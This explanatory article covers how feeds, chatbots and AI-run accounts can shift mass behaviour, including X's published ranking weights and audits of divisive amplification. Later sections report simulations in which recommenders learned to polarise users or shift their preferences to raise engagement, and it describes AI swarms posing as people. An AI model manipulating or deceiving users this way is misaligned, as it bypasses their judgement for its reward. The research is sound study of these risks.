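# Social media and smartphones as channels for AI-driven manipulation of mass behaviour

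## What the channel is and what counts as manipulation

Social media platforms are services such as Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X, where people post text, pictures and video. Most users reach them through a smartphone, and software chooses much of what appears on the screen. For years, that software has relied on AI models that predict what a person will click or watch. More recently, AI models have also begun to write posts, answer messages and hold conversations. The concern is that whoever controls such a system, or conceivably the system itself, could shift the beliefs, moods or behaviour of very large numbers of people without their noticing or agreeing.

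### What reaches a person, and what goes back

The biggest stream is the feed, the scrolling list of posts or videos in an app. A chronological feed shows the newest posts from followed accounts first. An algorithmic feed uses a recommender system, software that picks and orders items based on predictions about the user. Notifications, the short alerts on a locked screen, draw people back into the app, and the company behind the app controls their timing and content. For advertisements, the advertiser describes an audience and the platform's software picks the individuals. Private messages come from friends, businesses and strangers, and usually aren't ranked. The newest stream is chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT that reply in conversation and are built on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that reads and writes text.

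Data also flows from users back to the app. An app can log every tap, how long each video stayed on the screen, and which notifications the user responded to and when. None of that needs special permission, because it all happens inside the app. Access to location and the address book normally does need permission, which many people give once and forget. A chatbot collects richer data than any of these, because its users type out their reasons, doubts and troubles in full sentences.

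The return flow separates this channel from newspapers and television. An editor in 1990 printed one front page for everybody and could not see which paragraph a particular reader skipped. A platform can fit the next item to what one person did with the last one. This is called personalisation, and it relies mostly on engagement, meaning what users observably do with an item, such as liking, replying, sharing or watching.

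### How many people it reaches

The ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, 76% of the world's population, now use the internet (ITU, 2026). Among people aged ten and over, 84% own a mobile phone of some kind, according to a Xinhua news agency report on the same data, *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿* (王, 2026).

DataReportal's *Global social media statistics* gives the usual figure for social media use, 5.81 billion "user identities" at the start of October 2026. This overstates the number of people by an unknown amount, because platforms count accounts and some people hold several. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, appears to have just removed a significant number of accounts from the audience figures it gives advertisers. The typical user spends 19 hours and 18 minutes a week on social media, or about two and three-quarter hours a day, across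 six or seven platforms. Chatbots started later but are catching up. We Are Social, a marketing agency, put the active users of generative AI tools at 2.42 billion in April 2026, 29.2% of the world's population.

People spend much of that time on friends and funny videos, so news use is a better guide to political reach. In August 2026, 59% of US adults told the Pew Research Center that they get news from social media at least sometimes (Atske, 2026, *Social Media and News Fact Sheet*). The figure was 53% in 2020 and dipped to about half in the years after. The mix of platforms has changed more than the total. The share of adults who regularly get news on TikTok rose from 3% to 20% in six years, while the share for X, formerly Twitter, fell from 15% to 10%. Facebook still leads with 40%. Age makes a large difference on some platforms. For example, 39% of adults under 30 regularly get news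 on TikTok, compared with 4% of those 65 and over.

### The three places where AI enters

AI can act as the ranker, which selects the existing posts a person sees but doesn't write any. This is the oldest role and by far the largest, since every algorithmic feed depends on it. The platform's engineers set the target that the ranker optimises, typically a mix of predicted types of engagement.

AI can also be the writer or speaker, with an LLM producing the advertisement, post or chatbot reply. The aim comes from whoever instructs the LLM, whether that is a campaign, a shop, a fraudster or the company that built it.

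AI's newest role is operating social media accounts. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps and can act, for example by posting or replying. An agent with a profile and a photograph can pass as a person for weeks. A coordinated group of such accounts posing as independent people is called an AI swarm.

The roles depend on one another. Ten thousand AI-run accounts have little effect if the ranker places their posts too low for people to see, and a ranker can promote only what somebody has written. Distinguishing the roles is still useful because the evidence for each differs in kind and age, and a remedy for one, such as a chronological feed, may not affect another.

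### Persuasion, manipulation, deception, nudging

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses "manipulation" more strictly than in everyday use, where people apply it to almost any influence they dislike. The paper was written at Google DeepMind to support experiments on how a chatbot sways the people talking to it. It builds on the company's earlier framework, *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), which sorts kinds of influence by how they work on a person.

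In this scheme, persuasion covers any attempt to change what a person believes or does. Its benign form is rational persuasion. For example, a health service might text its patients that flu is rising locally, link to the figures and offer an appointment. The patient can see who sent the message and why, check the evidence, think it over and say no.

Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning. Suppose a betting app sends a user an offer minutes after a heavy loss, because its data show that people in that state rarely stop to think. Even if everything in the offer is true, it is manipulation because it works by reaching the user when they are unlikely to think it through.

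Deception is the special case in which the influencer deliberately causes a false belief. An account that poses as a nurse in the reader's town but is really software run from another country deceives the reader, even if everything it posts about the local hospital is accurate. The reader gives weight to the posts because of who seems to be writing them.

Nudging changes how a choice is presented but leaves the options open. The standard example is a default setting. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that before a 2023 experiment on X began, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. Users could switch by picking the other tab. Removing that tab would have been closer to coercion, which shuts options off. The boundary of nudging is not sharp, but at some point an app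 crosses it by relying on fatigue and inattention, for example by hiding the chronological feed four menus deep or quietly switching people back every morning.

The DeepMind definition fits feeds awkwardly because it requires *deliberately* getting around a person's capacity to reason. That suits a propagandist, or a chatbot with a hidden instruction, but a video platform's ranker can end up exploiting lonely people at two in the morning without anyone having decided that it should, if the viewing data reward it. Requiring intent would exclude most of the troubling cases. A test of whether the influence works by impairing reasoning can cover them, though that is harder to establish from outside than a written instruction is.

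The same work separates two kinds of harm, process harm and outcome harm. Manipulation causes process harm even when it fails, because it does not respect a person's ability to decide for themselves. It causes outcome harm only if it succeeds and the resulting belief or action is bad for the person. The betting offer that a user deletes unread causes process harm but no outcome harm. The fake nurse who talks someone into a vaccination they needed also causes process harm, although the outcome is good.

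Laws on manipulation tend to focus on outcomes. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues use a lower threshold, partly because no ethical experiment can seriously harm its participants, and partly because a harm too small to matter to one person may add up across a society. The second reason applies especially to platforms with billions of accounts. They also found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how much it influenced people, so tactics and effects have to be measured separately.

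### How researchers measure an effect

A field experiment randomly assigns people to conditions in their ordinary surroundings, here their own social media feeds. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the feed, so a later difference too large to be chance can be attributed to the feed. A survey can't usually show this. If it finds that people with algorithmic feeds hold different political views from people with chronological ones, the feed may have changed their views, but people with different views may also have chosen different feeds, or age may affect both.

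The X experiment shows how badly we can misjudge a feed's effect by comparing people who already use different feeds. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned active American users to the chronological or algorithmic feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks; 4,965 completed the final survey. The researchers also knew which feed each person had used beforehand. Among people who had been on the chronological feed and stayed there, 33.4% took the anti-Zelensky side on a question about Ukraine's president, compared with 41.0% of those who had been on the algorithmic feed and stayed there. Moving algorithmic users to the chronological feed did not close this 7.6-point gap. Their figure was 40.2%, and the difference from 41.0% was well within chance. Moving chronological users to the algorithmic feed raised their figure by 7.4 points, so the effect ran in only one direction, which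 the gap between existing users could not have shown.

Those "points" are percentage points, the difference between two percentages. The same 7.4-point rise is also an increase of about 22% on the starting figure, which sounds much larger, and press reports are not always clear about which figure they give.

Percentages suit yes-or-no questions. For scales and indexes researchers use the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much people differ on an outcome:

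effect in SD = (average of treated group − average of control group) ÷ SD of the outcome

Dividing an effect by the SD makes results from a mood questionnaire comparable with results from an index of political views. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, switching the X algorithm on moved people 0.12 SD in the conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of that size takes someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. That is small for an individual, and a common rule of thumb calls even 0.2 SD small. It could matter more across a population, because if everyone moved that much on an evenly split question, about five people in a hundred would change sides. But this is a projection, since the experiment found the shift only among people who had previously been on the chronological feed. They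 were a minority, and most had deliberately chosen that feed.

Affective polarisation is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other. It is usually measured with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate each group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 20 has a gap of 60 degrees. Opinions can change while this gap stays the same, so the two need separate measures. In the X experiment, opinions changed but the gap showed no detectable change in either direction. A finding that a feed "has political effects" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which outcome changed.

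Nearly all such studies have two limits. First, people do not always stick to the feed they are assigned (about 85% in the X study said they mostly or always had). Because the analysis compares groups as assigned, it probably understates the feed's effect on people who use it. The second limit is harder to fix. An experiment changes the feeds of a few thousand people, while their friends, newspapers and politicians behave as before. If an algorithm changes what politicians find worth saying, both groups hear it, so comparing them does not reveal that effect.

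A measured shift in opinion shows that a feed influenced people, but not whether it informed them or bypassed their judgement.

### Where the worry came from

Public unease about this channel is now common. About seven in ten Americans say social media companies have too much political power, and 55% say the same of news outlets (St. Aubin, 2026, *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much Power*). Much of this unease predates chatbots. In 2011 the activist Eli Pariser popularised the term "filter bubble" for a feed so closely fitted to its user that opposing views drop out. Complaints about misinformation and about feeds that promote inflammatory posts followed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) now lists "influence and manipulation" among the malicious uses of AI. It lists risks to human autonomy separately, among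 the systemic risks, which do not require anyone to intend harm.

The most distinctive argument of that second kind comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell argued that a recommender whose only target is clicks can get more of them by changing its users, as well as by learning what they like. People with narrow, fixed tastes click more reliably than people with broad, shifting ones, because they are easier to predict. If certain sequences of posts tend to make people's tastes narrower and more fixed, a system trained by trial and error to collect clicks over the long run can come to favour those sequences, even with no understanding of politics or people. Russell added that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click, in which case the system would push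 users towards the extremes.

The argument does not require a propagandist or even a careless engineer, but it does rest on two assumptions that might be false. The first is that extreme users are easier to predict in practice. The second is that the system's reward extends far enough into the future to count the later clicks gained by changing someone today. Researchers have since built formal models to test the reasoning, but whether it applies to real feeds depends first on what their ranking models predict and reward.

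## How a ranking model decides what appears on the screen

X is the easiest place to see what a ranking model predicts and rewards, because its AI developer, xAI, has published much of the code. The current system's first release came in January 2026, with updates in May and August. X's default feed, "For You", mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from strangers. When someone opens it, the software gathers a few thousand posts and predicts what that person would do with each one. It then turns the predictions into a score for each post and shows about 35 of the posts.

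### Gathering the candidates

The process starts with the user's recent likes, replies and shares, and the list of accounts they follow. Two searches then run at the same time. One pulls recent posts from followed accounts. The other looks for promising posts by anyone on X, using a method described in xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026). One neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, and a second turns each post into a list of the same length. The software multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The posts with the highest totals become candidates.

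Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, the user's own posts and anything the user has already seen. They also remove posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted, and posts containing words the user has muted.

### One prediction for each action

The remaining posts go to a transformer, the type of neural network behind LLMs. xAI adapted this one from Grok-1, an early version of the model behind its chatbot, but it predicts a user's actions instead of the next word. For each post, it estimates the probabilities that the user will like it, reply, repost it, mute the author, report it or take various other actions, and the number of seconds they will spend looking at it. codepointer's *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See* lists 18 probabilities and one time estimate in the January code. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August version, gives a total of about sixty.

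xAI reports that it has removed every hand-engineered feature from the system and most of the hand-written rules of thumb. The published ranking formula has no term for anger, or for cat pictures. If angry posts do well, that is because the model has learned from past behaviour that they draw the responses the formula rewards.

The formula itself is short:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability that this user takes the action)

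X left the weights out of the January and May releases and added them in August. *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) lists them. Copying a post's link to share it elsewhere has the largest positive weight, 20. Replies, quotes and shares by direct message have 5 each, following the author has 4, a repost has 1 and a like has 0.5. The negative weights are larger in magnitude: −234 for a report, −58.8 for muting the author, −43.2 for tapping "not interested" and −31.2 for a block.

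Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will take an action, not a count of what other people have already done. One report therefore doesn't cancel 468 likes, as many people concluded after dividing the size of the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5. Reports are also far rarer than likes, so their weight has to be large for a tiny probability to affect the score at all. A comment in the code gives this as one reason for the size of the weights. Because the weights reflect both how much X values an action and how often it happens, they don't directly show what X values.

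### Scoring two posts

Suppose a user follows an engineer who explains why repairs to a local bridge are running late, and a commentator who claims that supporters of the other party wanted the bridge to fail. The example below uses invented probabilities and the weights X published in August. The sum leaves out the remaining actions for simplicity.

| Action | Weight | Calm post: prediction | Calm post: points | Enraging post: prediction | Enraging post: points |
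|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 8% | 0.040 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.4% | 0.020 | 3% | 0.150 |
| Quote | 5 | 0.1% | 0.005 | 1% | 0.050 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.2% | 0.040 | 0.3% | 0.060 |
| Viewing time | 0.004 per second | 10 seconds | 0.040 | 15 seconds | 0.060 |
| Not interested | −43.2 | 0.05% | −0.022 | 0.2% | −0.086 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | −0.002 | 0.02% | −0.047 |
| **Score** | | | **0.121** | | **0.207** |

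The enraging post scores well above the other despite having half the predicted likes, mostly because of replies. The formula cannot distinguish furious replies from friendly ones.

But a small change in one prediction can reverse this order. If the model put this user's chance of reporting the enraging post at 6 in 10,000 instead of 2 in 10,000, the post's score would fall to 0.113 and the calm post would come first. The same post can therefore rank high for someone who enjoys arguing and low for someone who reports such posts.

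A newer rule can widen the gap by raising the reply weight from 5 to 20 on original posts when the author and the reader follow each other. If both of these posts came from mutual follows, the enraging one would score 0.657 and the calm one 0.181. X presumably meant to encourage conversation between friends, and the rule may do that for most posts. But the bonus is largest where the predicted chance of a reply is highest, regardless of the reply's tone.

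### From the score to the screen

The software then adjusts the summed score in several ways. If a post's negative predictions outweigh its positive ones, the software compresses its score into a narrow band just above zero, below the scores of all other posts. To give newcomers some exposure, it can raise one post with fewer than 1,000 impressions, from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around fifteenth place. When one author has several posts, the first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% and the third 43.75%, down to a minimum of 25%.

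Posts from strangers keep 75% of their score. In the example, the enraging post would still rank highest, with a score of 0.155, even if it came from a stranger. A final step holds back posts that closely resemble others in the set, giving up some score for variety.

The software picks 50 posts and runs a final check for spam, violence and other violations. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes 26 rules in this check that apply only to posts from authors the user doesn't follow. About 35 posts remain for the feed, and the advertising system can reorder them to avoid placing advertisements next to sensitive material.

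The published sum concerns what a user will do with one post now. Stuart Russell's argument that a recommender may gain from changing its users requires a reward that extends into the future, and the sum has none, except perhaps the weight on following an author. The people who set the weights do look further ahead. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, companies tune their feeds to raise session length, engagement and return visits per day, because these measure the attention they can sell to advertisers.

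### Old weights and missing parts

Two sets of weights for X are in circulation. Twitter, as X was then called, first published ranking code in 2023, and its documentation gave replies much more weight than the August list does. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's CSMaP, reported at the time that a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered was worth 75. Twitter changed the file soon afterwards, but some commentators still present numbers from that period as current. The Keyword, for example, says the new code gives replies a weight of 13.5, profile clicks 12 and an author's response 75. In the August list, replies have a weight of 5, profile clicks have 0, and an author's response doesn't appear.

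Even the August numbers may be out of date. In October, Elon Musk, who owns X, described new models that predict how long people will view a post and whether they will finish reading it. X has not explained how widely it uses these models or how much weight their predictions have relative to likes and replies, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

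The biggest omission from X's published code is the trained model that runs on its servers. xAI released a miniature version that outsiders can run, but the formula is only as informative as the probabilities that go into it. If the live model systematically overestimates how much people will engage with one party's posts, that would not show up in the formula's weights. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, made a related criticism of the January release in the institute's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, saying that AI fills most of the feed and that the data behind it are unclear. *What's missing*, a guide to the August code, also lists the advertising auction, the prompts for the AI that classifies posts, and several cut-offs for the safety rules. Outsiders also can't confirm that X runs the code it publishes.

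X has updated its published code less often than Musk promised. He promised regular updates in 2023 but, as Social Media Today notes, none came. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) quotes his January 2026 promise of a new release every four weeks, but the next big updates came in May and August. The release is still useful because it shows which behaviours X chose to reward, which is more than its competitors have volunteered.

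### TikTok, YouTube and Meta

Most of what is known about TikTok's formula comes from a leaked internal document, *TikTok Algo 101*, which the New York Times described in December 2021. The document gives a simplified score of the same form as X's. Predicted likes, comments and plays are each multiplied by a value and added together, along with expected playing time. The main difference from X is the data. TikTok fills the screen with one video at a time, so it can learn from how long a user watches each video before swiping away, even if the user never taps a button. It also relies less on whom the user follows.

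YouTube also uses watch time to rank videos. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016), a paper by three Google engineers, describes a ranker that predicts expected watch time instead of clicks, because ranking by clicks promotes videos with misleading titles that people soon abandon. YouTube has since added predictions of viewer satisfaction, trained on survey answers. This is a partial attempt to rank by what people say about a video as well as what they do with it, although most viewers never answer a survey, so the model has to predict their answers.

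Meta doesn't publish its weights. Its *Facebook Feed AI system* describes a set of models that work together on one feed and change frequently. Separate systems choose Instagram's suggested posts and advertisements. Meta's advertising models have grown quickly. In November 2025 the company described GEM, a recommendation model that it trains on a scale similar to an LLM's and uses to improve its smaller advertising models.

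Since 16 December 2025, Meta has also fed people's conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, into its models in most countries to personalise posts and advertisements. Someone who chats about hiking may see hiking groups and advertisements for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, health, political views, sexual orientation and some other sensitive subjects to target advertisements. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

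### Why hostile posts can do well

In X's code, replies and quotes add to a post's score, even when people write them to object to the post, mock it or correct it. If a person does this often and rarely blocks anyone, the model is likely to predict more replies and few blocks, and so show them more posts to argue with. codepointer explains this well for individual users, but also argues in the same article that thousands of likes outweigh a few blocks, which repeats the error of treating probabilities as counts.

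The large negative weights have the opposite effect. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* welcomed the similar penalties in the 2023 formula because they let users improve their feeds by marking what they don't want. But the penalties only help people who mark posts. Many who dislike a post read it with annoyance and scroll on, and the system records some extra seconds of viewing time.

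The most direct evidence on whether the mechanism matters in practice comes from an audit of Twitter. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited about 800 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the posts at the top of each person's algorithmic feed and the posts a chronological feed would have shown at that moment. Participants, who were not told which feed a post came from, then judged how angry its author was, whether it attacked a political group, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

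Among the political posts the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% showed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. Readers also said the algorithm's political posts left them feeling worse about the other side. Because each person rated posts from both feeds, differences between users can't explain the result. The audit measured what the feed contained and how people felt immediately after reading, but not any lasting change in their attitudes. It also predates X's current ranking model by almost three years.

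The same data showed a gap between engagement and stated preference. Participants slightly preferred the posts that the algorithm picked overall, but not the political posts it picked. Re-ranking posts by what participants said they wanted reduced anger and hostility, but it would also have shown people less from the other political side, which might have made their feeds more one-sided.

A newer study of X found a similar mismatch with broader values. Researchers led by Ziv Epstein, then at Stanford University, asked 715 users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and compared their answers with the content of their feeds. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to appear in the For You feed than posts in line with them. Some of that could arise because people follow accounts they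 agree with, so posts from strangers tend to fit their values less well. But the team also found that users were more likely to engage with content they disagreed with, as the engagement explanation predicts. X served more of this content to Democrats, for reasons that remain unclear, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026).

### Facebook's change of weights in 2018

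A change to Facebook's feed was close to a natural test of the same mechanism, on a far larger scale. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", with more from friends and family and less passive video. The company said this would be better for people's well-being. Internal documents leaked in 2021 by Frances Haugen, a former employee, suggest it also had a commercial motive, because users had been commenting and posting less.

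The Wall Street Journal published the weights. A like counted for one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare for five, and a substantial comment for thirty. One of the emoji was an angry face, so an angry reaction earned a post five times as many points as a like. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* summarises a later Washington Post analysis of how these weights changed over the years.

Facebook's own researchers soon found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were especially common among reshared posts, and warned of unhealthy effects on politics and news. Political parties in Europe told the company that the change had pushed them towards attacks. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from half to 80%. The team was judging its own behaviour and had an obvious reason to blame Facebook. Even so, its account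 is an example of the change in politicians' behaviour that experiments on individual users can't detect.

Facebook later reduced the weight of the angry reaction in steps, and set it to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and were just as active as before.

### How much of it do people seek out?

Much of what a ranker selects comes from accounts that users chose. The best evidence for this is in the Twitter audit, where more than half of the political posts in the chronological feed were angry even without engagement ranking. The algorithm raised that share by ten percentage points.

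Studies of other services also find that users seek out partisan material. In *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2023) compared the results that Google showed people with the links they clicked and the news sites they visited. People's choices were more partisan than the search results. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) tracked the browsing of 1,181 Americans. Most viewing of extremist channels came from a small group who already held strong racial or gender resentments, and they typically arrived through subscriptions or links from other sites. YouTube rarely recommended such channels to people who didn't already watch them. The data date from 2020, after YouTube had changed its recommender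 to reduce such recommendations, so the findings don't rule out that the earlier version made them more often.

These findings weaken the claim that feeds force hostility on unwilling people. The ranker still plays a part, since a system that learns from clicks will show someone with a mild taste for political fights many more of them. It is also unclear which evidence of a person's wishes should count. People may tell a researcher they want less anger because it sounds respectable, or they may tap on impulse and regret it. Michael Bernstein, senior author on the value study, argues that platforms should give people's stated values as much weight as their engagement. Facebook's experience with the angry face offers some support for his view, because rewarding that reaction turned out not to be what kept people using the app.

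## Whether a recommender can learn to change its users

Suppose a user of X doesn't click on a post about a burglary, but seeing it makes them more interested in crime stories. When they click on crime posts next month, X's published formula credits those clicks to the new posts and not to the burglary post. A ranker trained to maximise engagement over months would credit the burglary post too. For such a ranker, a post can be worth showing if it changes the user in a way that increases later engagement, even if the user ignores the post itself.

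Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train a system to optimise long-term results. The system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Whether a recommender trained this way would learn to change its users depends on what it can observe, how far into the future it counts rewards, and how easily users change.

### Recommendation as a decision process

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process, a standard description of a problem in which each choice affects the choices that come later. For a feed, it has five parts:

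- The state is what the system has on record about the user, such as recent clicks.
- An action is the post, or set of posts, that the system shows next.
- The reward is a number for the result, for example 1 for a click and 0 for no click.
- The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state after each action.
- The discount factor, γ, sets how much later rewards count.

The system looks for the actions that make this sum as large as possible on average:

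total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward from the next post, r₁ from the one after, and so on. If γ is 0, only the next post matters. If γ is 0.999, a click a hundred posts from now still counts for 90% of a click today.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, argue that this description leaves out the user's opinions and interests. In their example, two students, Alice and Bob, click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicks because she cares about politics, and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. The system's records of them are identical, but Alice is more likely than Bob to click on an article about national politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans add a hidden variable for the user's opinions and interests. This variable affects what the user clicks, and the posts the user sees can change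 it.

That creates a route from a recommendation, through a change in the user's opinions, to a higher reward later. Kasirzadeh and Evans call using this route "user tampering". They say a system can learn to do it if influencing opinions would raise its expected reward. The system exploits the route only if its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced in a world where posts had no effect on opinions. This is hard to test on a real feed, because nobody can train one in such a world.

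### When polarising a user pays

An example with invented numbers shows how the discount factor determines the outcome. A left-leaning user clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones. Right-wing posts annoy this user into becoming more partisan, and after seeing five of them, the user permanently starts clicking on 60% of left-wing posts.

The system has 30 posts to show. If all of them are left-wing, it can expect 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If it opens with five right-wing posts and then shows 25 left-wing ones, it can expect 5 × 0.1 + 25 × 0.6 = 15.5. Provoking the user costs 1.5 clicks early on and gains 5 later. Discounting shrinks the later gain more than the early cost:

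| Discount factor | Left-wing posts only | Provoke first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 3.83 | 3.70 |
| 0.95 | 6.28 | 7.16 |
| 0.999 | 11.83 | 15.25 |

Provocation starts to pay at a discount factor of about 0.91, where a click ten posts later is worth 39% of a click now.

The size of the change in the user matters just as much. If the five posts raised the click rate from 40% to only 45%, provoking the user would bring 11.75 clicks without discounting, and fewer clicks than the simple strategy at every discount factor. Over 300 posts, however, provoking the user would bring more clicks than the simple strategy if that small rise lasted.

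### What simulated recommenders learned

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a slightly richer version of this problem and let a system find its own strategy through Q-learning, a training method that keeps an estimate of the total future reward for each action in each state and corrects it as results come in. The system made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, with a discount factor of 0.999. Posts from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on their own side's posts, up to a limit of 75%.

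With left-wing users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, although few of them got clicks. It then switched to left-wing posts for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist, whom the rule could not polarise, it matched the user's tastes. The same pattern appeared with types of user absent from training. The system tracked only how many posts it had shown from each source and how many clicks they received, not users' opinions.

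This shows that a standard method can learn to increase its reward by changing the user's opinions when that is possible. It doesn't show that this would work on real people, because Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the rule that polarises the simulated users themselves, drawing on research in which exposure to the other side hardened some people's views. They also found that a crude alternative, which picked sources at random for ten posts and then stuck with whichever had done best, earned similar rewards. They consider this a further reason to worry, since repeated training still led to the polarising strategy when a mostly harmless one was nearly as good. But it also suggests that a designer could rule out tampering with little loss of reward, at least in this simulation.

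*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows why setting a recommender's discount factor to zero may not be enough to stop it from learning to change its users. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm's behaviour changes the data it later receives. A news recommender can cause it by changing its readers' interests or by driving some readers away, either of which can make the remaining clicks easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive to cause such a shift "hidden" if the learner behaves as though the incentive were not there. Changing the training procedure can then make the learner act on it, even if the reward stays the same.

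Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point in the next round. A learner that maximises only its immediate reward should therefore defect, and simple learners nearly always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to cooperate scored better over time and got copied, so large populations often ended up cooperating.

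In a simulated news service, recommenders trained in this way became accurate sooner and changed their readers' interests faster and further. The simulation assumed that seeing a topic always increases interest in it, so some change was certain, but selection between learners increased it. Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners between groups of users, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news service.

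This result matters for real platforms because companies also choose between rankers. They test versions on users for weeks and tend to keep the one that brings more people back. In principle, that could favour a version that changes its users, even if every version predicts only the next click.

### Estimating and penalising the shift

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to check for such changes before a recommender goes live. The method first trains a model on records of what past users saw and chose, to estimate how preferences change. It then runs the proposed recommender on simulated users and estimates how much the items they choose would have appealed to them with their initial preferences, and with the preferences they would have developed if the feed had been random. The random feed stands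 in for natural change. Designers can also use the results in training to penalize unwanted shifts.

The simulation gave these scores, where higher is better:

| Recommender | Appeal to the user as changed | Appeal by starting preferences | Appeal by random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

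The long-term system without a penalty got the most engagement, but it did so with items that its users would not have valued when they started. The penalty largely fixed this problem but reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but it is a 30% drop, to a score lower than even the short-sighted system's. Few companies that depend on advertising would voluntarily accept a loss of that size.

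The penalised system also had an advantage in this comparison, because its training reward combined the same three measures. Its good scores show that the training worked, but their value as evidence depends on the benchmarks being sensible, and a random feed is an odd standard for how a person's preferences would naturally develop. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out a similar problem with any system tied to a user's old preferences, which would keep showing too little politics to someone who had become interested in it for their own reasons.

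Carroll and colleagues also designed their simulated users so that a long-term system would manipulate them. The users became easier to predict when their tastes moved to certain areas, much as Russell supposed that people with extreme views are easier to predict. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real settings may not have this property.

### Shifts that need no incentive

In the same simulation, the short-sighted recommender pushed users in the same direction as the long-term one, though less far. It was not rewarded for changing users, but it showed them what they were likely to choose, and their tastes shifted toward what they saw.

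D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, tested a related feedback loop on real people, using a ranking that only counts popularity. In 2025 they first showed 432 Americans lists of ten news articles in random order. Each list covered one event, with sources from across the political spectrum. Participants picked one article to read and said whether they would like or share it. About half of those with strongly left-wing or right-wing views said they would, compared with 30–40% of moderates and centrists. Each position in the list also attracted about 9% more clicks than the one below it.

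Another 1,534 people then used lists whose order changed as others clicked. In the neutral version, every click counted equally and everyone saw the same order. In the other version, a click followed by a like or share counted 101 times as much as a plain click, and left-wing, centrist and right-wing participants each had a list based only on their own group's choices. In this version, left-wing and right-wing participants clicked about 20% more often on the most extreme articles from their own side and 15–20% less often on centrist articles. For right-wing participants, the most right-wing articles moved up from an average position of 7.7 to 3.2.

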